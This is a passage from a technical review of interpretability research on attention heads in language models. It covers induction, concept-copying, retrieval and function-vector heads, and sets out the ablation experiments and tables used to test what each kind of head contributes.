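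They ablated a head by replacing its output with the output it produced on the same prompt with correct sums. Ablating the eight previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, and did the same when the examples were off by two. Ablating the six later heads lowered accuracy on the off-by-one pattern from 86% to zero and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Ablating six random heads changed little.

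This result supports a broader version of the two-step idea, but it doesn't test induction as Olsson and colleagues describe it. In ordinary induction, the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys, which help determine where the induction head attends. Ye and colleagues found their previous-token heads by tracing what feeds the later heads' values, which determine what those heads copy. These previous-token heads are also in the last third of the network, which is unusually late. Ye and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, but they report removing the previous-token heads only in Gemma.

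### How much of induction the account explains

Previous-token heads might supply only part of what an induction head uses, even if removing them stopped induction completely. Causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation, can test this. It replaces every input that should be irrelevant under a proposed explanation with input from another text, then measures how much of the performance remains.

Researchers applied it to a two-layer model without MLPs that had two induction heads and one clear previous-token head. They used only predictions made right after tokens where induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs that matter under the two-step account and measured how much of this increase disappeared.

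| Claim tested | Increase in loss undone |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the attended token itself | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head reading the previous token | 79% |
| Queries come only from the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The claim about previous-token heads is fairly well supported, and the claim about queries is the weakest. The simple account fails mainly because it leaves out information. The combined figure rose to 76% when the researchers let the keys and queries depend on the last three tokens and included the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token, and including them raised the figure to between 86% and 91%, depending on how strictly the researchers specified what each head does.

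The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". It also behaved differently after "a" and "an". Adding a simple rule for such cases raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94%.

### A thinner body of evidence

Separate teams have removed groups of induction heads from several families of language model, often from models that copied almost perfectly beforehand. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compared such removals with random ones in a model as large as InternLM2-20B. There is much less direct evidence that copying in ordinary language models needs previous-token heads. It comes mainly from the three models in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, where baselines were low and the controls were doubtful. The cleaner experiments used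 small models without MLPs, trained on images or to fill in gaps.

A better test would use long exact repeats, which even GPT-2 small copies well. It would remove only previous-token heads that come before the induction heads, then compare the damage with that from removing many random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

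## Heads that copy tokens, meanings and distant facts

A model can copy random tokens only one at a time, but in ordinary text it might copy a word such as "windowpane" as a unit, even though the word takes up several tokens. Someone copying out "the false azure in the windowpane" by hand similarly remembers whole words and spells them, without checking every letter. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models use both methods, with largely different heads for each. Token copiers copy the next single token, and concept copiers copy the meaning of a whole word.

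### Scoring the two kinds of copying

The test checks how far ahead a head's output helps the model predict tokens. For example, a prompt might contain some random tokens followed by "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the prompt repeats the random tokens and the "w". In a second version, Feucht and colleagues replace everything before the line break with other random tokens, so the prompt no longer makes "waxwing" predictable. They then take one head's output from the first version, at the last token before the second "w", and insert it at the same place in the second version.

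A head's concept copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of "ax", averaged over 1,024 names and other multi-token terms. The token "ax" is two tokens away from the position where they insert the output, so a head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" and would not be expected to raise that of "ax". For the token copying score, they replace "waxwing" with random tokens and average the increase in the probability of the first one.

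A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens in a row, whatever they mean. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the second of several random tokens. The largest increases were at most a third as large as those for real terms.

Token copiers and concept copiers also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token copiers attend to the first token, "window", and its concept copiers attend to the last, "ane". The last token is a sensible place to look for the word's meaning, because only there has the model read the whole word.

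Single heads have very small effects. The strongest concept copier in Llama-2-7B raises the second token's probability by only about 0.001, and no other head raises it by nearly as much. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which heads to ablate than as evidence in themselves.

### Removing one kind at a time

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the first nine entries of a second list, then scored their predictions of the first token of the tenth entry. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies of the words. One task used nonsense made of random tokens instead of words. The researchers mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of one kind at every position, using averages from 1,024 unrelated documents. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

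| Task | Token copiers removed | Concept copiers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little or no effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little or no effect | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because each removal harms a different task and leaves the other intact. This comparison is a stronger control than removing random heads, which might do little damage to any task.

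The model can still copy English words after losing either group of heads alone, presumably because either kind can do it. Someone who tested only that task would conclude that neither group matters. The difference between the groups is also smaller for single-token words, where copying the next token is nearly the same as copying the whole word.

The effect is easier to see in text the models generate. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token copiers from Llama-2-7B, about 3% of its heads, and gave it a literary sentence to copy. The model paraphrased the sentence instead, leaving out "not without pleasure", changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", and reordering the end. After the same kind of ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same job. These are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because removing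 more heads could stop the copying altogether. Still, a model probably needs some record of a sentence's meaning to rephrase it this closely.

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept copiers while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads had supplied the meaning, while the language still came from the second prompt. Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, could instead change the language while keeping the word's meaning.

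### Where the division blurs

In all four models tested, removing concept copiers harmed translation and the ability to produce synonyms and antonyms much more than it harmed verbatim copying. Llama-3-8B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, except that capitalizing words seemed to depend on both concept copiers and token copiers.

OLMo-2-7B is a partial exception, because removing its concept copiers also damaged the copying of nonsense. Its top concept copiers and top token copiers overlap more than those of the Llama models, so the ablation may also have removed some token copiers. The model did badly too when it had to reproduce a whole list of English words from the beginning. With 32 token copiers removed, it wrote lines such as "English to French" and none of the words.

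Pythia-6.9B is a clearer exception. Removing its token copiers harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms too, although the model could still copy English words. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be "somewhat fused" because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. OLMo-2-7B is compatible with this idea, since some of its top concept copiers had high token copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, though, and the four models also differ in design and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

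*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by another team (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), provides some support. It studies texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. Its analysis of attention heads also found two competing routes. One retrieves the technician and the pronoun as a unit and involves a fairly small set of heads. The other repeats the most recent pronoun and is spread over more of the network.

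### Loose matching with literal copying

A head can also go beyond verbatim repetition by matching tokens that are related but not identical. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that induction heads in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic, often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or its antonym, or "aunt" with "uncle". Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

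One of these heads matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in a poem. Luger and colleagues separated the computation that determines where the head attends from the computation that determines what it writes. The first part matched the vowel sound at the end of a line. The second part raised the score of the token at the attended position, here a line break, as it would in a literal induction head.

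The rhyming head finds its source by a loose match and then copies a token, whereas the concept copiers of Feucht and colleagues supply a meaning, which the model can express in another language. The induction score doesn't detect loose matches, so removing the heads with the highest scores may leave heads like the rhyming one in place.

The two studies also disagree about where the different heads are. Feucht and colleagues found concept copiers mainly in the early to middle layers, and token copiers scattered more widely, with more of them in late layers. Part of this pattern comes from their scoring, because a head's output at one position can affect a prediction at the next position only if a later layer carries it there. A head in the last layer therefore always scores zero for concept copying, whatever it copies.

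Luger and colleagues based their account on examples and on the heads' internal computations, not on ablation. They also warn against naming a head after one task. One head they studied earlier for its role in measuring line length also links the two halves of years such as 1776 and links the pieces of long words. Ablating it would affect all three tasks, so a test of only one would miss the effects on the other two.

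### Finding a fact in a long text

A model often has to copy information from a sentence that shares few words with its current text. For example, it may have to answer a question about picnics using a long document that mentions a good place for one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that make this possible and called them retrieval heads.

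Wu and colleagues used the "needle in a haystack" test, hiding a short statement in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. As the model answers, a head scores a hit each time the token it attends to most is in the hidden statement and matches the token the model writes. The head's retrieval score is the share of the statement's tokens on which it scores a hit. They averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

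By this definition, about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads in models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, which had 6 to 34 billion parameters or combined several smaller networks. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Later training, such as training to follow instructions or read longer texts, left the scores of individual heads mostly unchanged, with correlations above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants. The correlation between families was below 0.1, but this is uninformative because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another.

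Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the models first gave incomplete answers, such as mentioning a sandwich but not the park where one should eat it, and then wrote fluent sentences with invented content.

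### Replications with stricter controls

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the search in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He used a simpler measure, how often a head attends most to the hidden statement just before the model answers. Retrieval heads made up 4.1% of the heads in Llama-2, 4.6% in Llama-3.1, 7.5% in Qwen2.5 and 8.5% in OLMo-2. He then masked these heads in two of the models and asked those models for a random five-character passphrase hidden in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

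*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with eight questions on each text of about 32,000 tokens. The questions involve finding hidden facts, following a chain of variable assignments, or using real encyclopedia paragraphs placed among irrelevant ones. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the words of a question to its answer, even when the model reads the question separately from the text. Their random comparison sets included, for each masked head, another head from the same layer.

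Both studies used zero ablation. The table gives scores out of 100. For the long documents, the last column gives the median over 23 random sets of 16 heads or 10 random sets of 64, with the range in brackets.

| Test | Model | Heads masked | Intact | Without retrieval heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passphrase | OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Passphrase | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
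| Long documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (52.6–85.5) |
| Long documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (37.8–70.7) |
| Long documents | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (52.8–71.2) |

In every row, removing retrieval heads does more harm than removing random heads, but the difference varies in size. Removing random heads did no harm in the passphrase test, while removing 64 random heads from the chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B typically lowered its score by more than 30 points. The tests differ in difficulty, and Bayram's random heads didn't have to come from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

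Three of the 23 random sets of 16 heads did at least as much damage to Llama-3.1-8B as the retrieval heads. Ma and colleagues traced this to two heads in one layer. The five most harmful random sets were the only ones that contained either head. Masking one of these heads alone lowered the score from 82.5 to 65.5. Masking the other lowered it to 72.2, although this drop wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without these two heads, all five sets did less damage than the retrieval heads. An experiment with a single random set could easily have drawn one of these five and found no difference between random heads and retrieval heads. Ranking heads by their attention to the answer therefore misses at least one head that the task needs.

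Masking retrieval heads harms more than the search for hidden facts. In Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues found that it lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also harmed answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions when the model wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when it answered directly. This makes sense because each step of written reasoning refers back to the question and to earlier steps. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested models acting as agents, with records of earlier attempts in their prompts. Masking the top ten retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama-3.1-8B, removed much of the benefit of these records, while masking random heads had little effect.

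Separate teams have repeated the main finding in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and OLMo families, ablating random heads as a control. The replications with the clearest figures use only zero ablation, which removes a head's constant output as well as the part that varies with the input. In the passphrase test, at least, the constant output couldn't have supplied the right answer, because the characters were random each time.

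### Removing part of each head

Bayram also ablated parts of retrieval heads. Most recent models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. The slow pairs are better suited to long distances because they make few full turns between distant tokens.

Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in each of 30 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B. The model's accuracy on the passphrase test fell from 100% to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left it at 98%. Zeroing 16 dimensions instead of 32 lowered accuracy to 88.5%, but had no effect in other heads in the same layers. The damage therefore depends on both which heads and which dimensions are zeroed.

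The effect on accuracy depends heavily on how many retrieval heads the experiment includes. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the slow dimensions in 31% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Zeroing them in 62% of the heads lowered it by 22.5 points, and zeroing them in all of the heads lowered it by 69. The first result alone would have suggested that Mistral doesn't use these dimensions for retrieval.

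### A set that changes from token to token

A fixed list of retrieval heads is based on an average over many tests. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that a few heads, 12 in one Llama-2 model and 36 in one Yi model, were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to particular phrases. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this variation token by token in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads qualified as retrieval heads at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified at least once. On average, the sets of retrieval heads for two consecutive tokens shared only 28% of their combined heads.

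Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice, first to identify the heads that were retrieving at that moment, and then to mask them before the model produced its token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads chosen at random or from the top of a fixed list.

The comparison gives the changing set an advantage, because the first run shows which heads are attending to the token the model is about to write, and a fixed list can't reflect that information. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed list leaves out heads that matter at particular moments, but it doesn't show that the heads on the list are unimportant.

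Masking the active heads also caused other heads to start retrieving. Once five or more active heads were masked, four to seven heads from the fixed top 20 typically did so. They made up for only part of the loss, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

### How retrieval heads differ from induction heads

An induction head finds its source by matching the current token with an earlier one. A retrieval head has to find the information needed to answer a question, which may not follow any repeated token. The difference is clearest at the start of an answer. Once the model has written "Dolores", an ordinary induction head can find "Dolores" in the hidden statement and attend to "Park", which counts as a hit under Wu and colleagues' definition. Their retrieval score therefore counts both finding a statement and continuing to copy it.

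This may be one reason why different measures identify different heads. Bayram compared his measure, taken just before the answer, with one that tracks attention while the model writes the answer. Of the heads on either list of top heads, only 22% were on both in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2. The number of retrieval heads is also unstable. Bayram counted 300 to 449 in late training checkpoints of OLMo-2 but only 87 in the finished model, a much larger difference than the modest variation he reports between test settings.

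Other methods select heads without requiring literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selects them by how much attention the question gives to the relevant document, and *DySCO* (2026) notes that researchers typically keep the top 1% to 2% of heads by this measure. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) uses another method, and its top eight heads include none of the needle test's top eight in Llama-3.1-8B and two of them in Mistral-7B. The term "retrieval head" is therefore less precise than "induction head", and results for heads selected by one method may not hold for those selected by another.

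Ma and colleagues measured how much retrieval heads overlap with induction heads. Across all the heads of a model, the rank correlation between their retrieval measure and the induction score was 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 in Mistral-7B and 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The 16 retrieval heads in Llama had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. When a word in the question also appeared in the text, 9% of the question word's attention in these heads went to the tokens right after the matching word in the text, compared with 0.4% in other heads. In Llama, retrieval heads as a group behave much like induction heads, although their average score is far below the scores of the strongest induction heads.

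The retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B attend to the matching word itself instead of the token after it. Their average induction score is 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the model's other heads. Yet masking 16 of them did more damage than masking any of the 23 random sets of heads. In this model, at least, finding information in a long text depends on heads that a search for induction heads would mostly miss.

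## Few-shot learning: induction heads or function-vector heads

A few-shot prompt gives a model some worked examples and then a new case, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The right answer, "Cairo", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. It has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals, then recall Egypt's. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most learning from context, including abstract tasks, but called their evidence on such tasks in large models only suggestive.

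Function-vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found a small group of heads whose outputs can be combined into a vector that represents a task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the task, then added the averages together. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives the example of a vector for antonyms, which can make a model answer with an antonym even when the prompt doesn't demonstrate the task.

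In ordinary models with more than about a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, at least on the tasks researchers have used to compare them with induction heads. Ablation studies at first seemed to disagree about which kind of head matters, though most of the dispute is now settled. One study found that few-shot accuracy collapses without induction heads, and another found that it hardly changes.

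### Removing induction heads from larger models

The best evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction heads comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, in which Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM), using averages from unrelated text. For comparison, they ablated random heads from the same layers.

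Many of the tasks used made-up labels, so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the examples. In one task, a sequence of letters with a pattern, such as "X H X H", is "Foo", and a sequence with no pattern is "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracy as a percentage, with 10 examples per prompt for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task.

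| Task | Model | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeating letters | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
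| Word pairs, four labels | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In this study, removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered its score on repeating letters by 31.6 points, which later papers often cite as a drop of about 32%. Removing 3% lowered scores by up to 39.8 points and left Llama close to guessing on all three letter patterns in the study.

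Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. Removing 1% of induction heads from Llama reduced this gain by 63.8% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On judging sentiment, it reduced the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On detecting hate speech, however, removing induction heads hurt no more than removing random ones. In most tasks, accuracy without examples fell less than accuracy with them, so removing induction heads mainly damaged the model's ability to use examples.

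Another experiment on the made-up labels left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. For the letter patterns, this meant blocking attention to labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on repeating letters to 65.3%, not far from the 59.7% after full ablation. In InternLM, blocking often did more harm than ablation.

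This is good evidence that the heads rely on attending to the examples' labels, but not that they work by copying. A head that summarizes the task also has to get its information from the examples, so it would probably stop working too if it couldn't attend to the labels.

Removing a few induction heads doesn't always hurt performance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that Llama-3.1-8B did better on the same letter patterns after three induction heads were removed. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge a larger gap in their evidence. They compared induction heads only with random heads, so another specialized kind of head might matter as much or more.

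### Scoring a function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made the missing comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were GPT-2 models and one was Llama 2. They scored each head as follows:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and averaged the head's output. Call the average $\bar{a}$.
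2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "Greece" might come with "Beijing" and the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the head's output with $\bar{a}$, and measured how much more probable the right answer $y$ became.

The function-vector score on one prompt is therefore

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

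where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of $y$. If "Cairo" has a probability of 5% after the shuffled prompt and 8% once the head's average is in place, the score is 0.03. The average comes from prompts about many different countries, so it can't contain much about Egypt. A head with a high score must be supplying something about the task in general.

The function-vector score gives function-vector heads an advantage in comparisons of few-shot accuracy, because it measures a head's effect on few-shot tasks, which the induction score does not. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. The tasks include naming capitals, translating words, classifying news and picking an item from a list.

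### Sparing the other kind of head

The two scores mostly pick out different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a top function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

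The correlation makes results hard to interpret when an experiment removes more than a few heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores would rank about 72nd. Removing the top 5% of induction heads (51 heads) would leave it in place, but removing the top 10% (102 heads) would remove it too, and the experimenter would attribute the damage to the loss of induction.

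In their simplest ablations, Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by induction score or function-vector score and mean-ablated the top 1% to 20%. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and nearly as much as removing function-vector heads as the number of heads grew. The two sets also overlapped more as they grew, so heads in both sets could have caused some of the drop.

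They then repeated the ablations "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, but removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds had similar effects only in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters. The results were similar when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another, randomly chosen head.

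These results may explain part of what Crosbie and Shutova found, since their ablations of induction heads didn't exclude heads that were also function-vector heads. But in Llama-3-8B, removing only about ten heads caused most of the damage on repeating letters, and the top-ranked induction heads and function-vector heads usually overlap little. The difference in tasks probably matters too. With labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer is always in the prompt, and the model can't get it from anywhere else. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test made-up labels, so induction heads may still be important for tasks that use them.

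### What exclusion can establish

The evidence for function-vector heads is stronger than the evidence for induction heads. Removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% by induction score still harms few-shot learning, so it can't depend only on the strongest induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt use this result to argue against the idea that function-vector heads matter only when they also perform induction. But a head outside the top 2% can still have a higher induction score than 90% of the others, which weakens their argument.

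The finding that induction heads matter little calls for more caution. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, so excluding the highest-scoring heads removes the most useful ones from the induction group. The remaining heads are unsurprisingly less useful.

Suppose a head finds the example answers by matching the colon before each one, as an induction head would, and then writes a summary of the task. It would score highly as both an induction head and a function-vector head, so excluding function-vector heads from the induction group would leave it out. Removing the head would harm performance, but the ablation would not show whether the model needed the matching, the summary or both.

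In Ye and colleagues' "1+1=3" problems, the six heads that add the extra one look like real cases of this. They read the earlier answers much as induction heads would, but each outputs a different part of the instruction to add one.

Heads with two roles are less of a problem when the ablation is small. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads don't overlap, the exclusion rule skips no heads until more than 2% are ablated. Up to that point, the experiment compares two separate sets of heads.

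The exclusion results show that the model can do without the induction heads outside the function-vector group on these tasks, as long as the function-vector heads remain. Few-shot learning may still involve induction, and induction heads may have played a part in how the model learned the skill.

### Why token-loss difference gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. With exclusion, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, reversing the earlier order, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues had relied on this measure, so their disagreement with later work is largely about what "in-context learning" means.

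*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, by Kapl and colleagues, helps explain the reversal. They removed 9% of heads from models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the loss at each position in ordinary text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a fairly constant amount, whereas removing induction heads raised it more at later positions.

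Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.5 nats at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 to both losses, the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 to the early loss and 0.2 to the later loss, the difference falls to 0.25. Judged by this difference, only the induction heads matter, even though removing function-vector heads makes the model worse at both positions. In the ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues tested, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads, even late in the text.

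### The replication, and models built from repeated layers

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion in newly trained models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used 19 few-shot tasks from the same sources and scored each answer by how many of its words were right.

At 3 billion parameters, they compared three designs. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated the middle four until it had 36, and the copies then trained separately. The third, a "looped" model, ran a block of eight layers twice, so it had fewer parameters for the same number of steps.

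In all three designs, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did. This matches Yin and Steinhardt's result, and it comes from a separate team that used different models. The test tasks were nearly the same, though, so the replication provides little evidence about other kinds of few-shot problems.

The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When a larger share of the induction heads was removed, their few-shot scores and token-loss differences both fell further. Late in a text, removing induction heads also hurt them more than removing function-vector heads did, which was not true of the ordinary model.

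A plausible reason for the grown model's result is that duplicating a layer also duplicates its induction heads. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model descended from two heads in the original four-layer version. But Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each design at each size, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the contrast.

The few-shot test may also underestimate how much induction heads contribute. Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and while the model generated its answer, so induction heads could still affect the result while the model processed the examples. Crosbie and Shutova ablated heads throughout the prompt, which may be another reason they found larger effects.

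### Training models to copy more, or less

If induction heads were the basis of few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short copying exercises into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At each size, they used the same amount of compute to train the models with and without the exercises.

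The exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes, but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on 19 simple few-shot tasks. It also had the stronger induction heads, even though the exercises were meant to train them.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Each layer has only 12 to 24 heads, so they removed one per layer, or 4% to 8% of the model's heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average few-shot score.

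| Parameters | Ordinary text: without induction heads | Ordinary text: without random heads | With copying exercises: without induction heads | With copying exercises: without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every case, and hurt it most in the models trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced redundant induction heads that could compensate when others were removed. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% gain, which suggests that its scores are noisy.

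These ablations didn't leave function-vector heads intact, so they can't show which kind of head caused the damage. They mainly show that a model with more visible induction heads doesn't necessarily depend on them more.

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed the Pythia models through training and saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. They found that many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, and that no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism, but the order in which the heads appeared can't show that induction was necessary.

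Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging copying from the start of training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model and ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. They trained a second model normally on the same text.

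The treatment worked, though not completely. At the end of training, accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than in the normal model. Only one of the 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the drop in accuracy wasn't caused by training on fewer tokens.

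The model trained against copying could still learn from examples. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than extracting it from the input, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers differed from that of the new case, the model trained against copying scored 22.1% and the normal model only 15.1%. The normal model evidently got some of its answers by copying. Function-vector heads still developed despite the training against copying, and few-shot accuracy still depended on them.

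This suggests that strong induction heads needn't come first, and it is better evidence on that question than ablation. However, the accuracies are low, with word translation at only 4% to 6%. The main results come from one training run of each kind, although two extra pairs of runs and a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The model also kept some ability to copy, so a weak form of induction could still have helped.

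The token-loss difference was misleading here too. It rose suddenly in the normal model and got worse over training in the other, even though both learned few-shot tasks at about the same time. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the two models did equally well. Copying could predict almost a third of the tokens in their training text, so the usual measure mostly reflects copying.

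### Recognizing the possible answers

In classification tasks, induction heads may help a model recognize which labels are possible. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish this from choosing the right label. Their task-recognition heads write vectors that point towards the label words in general, while their task-learning heads favour the right label.

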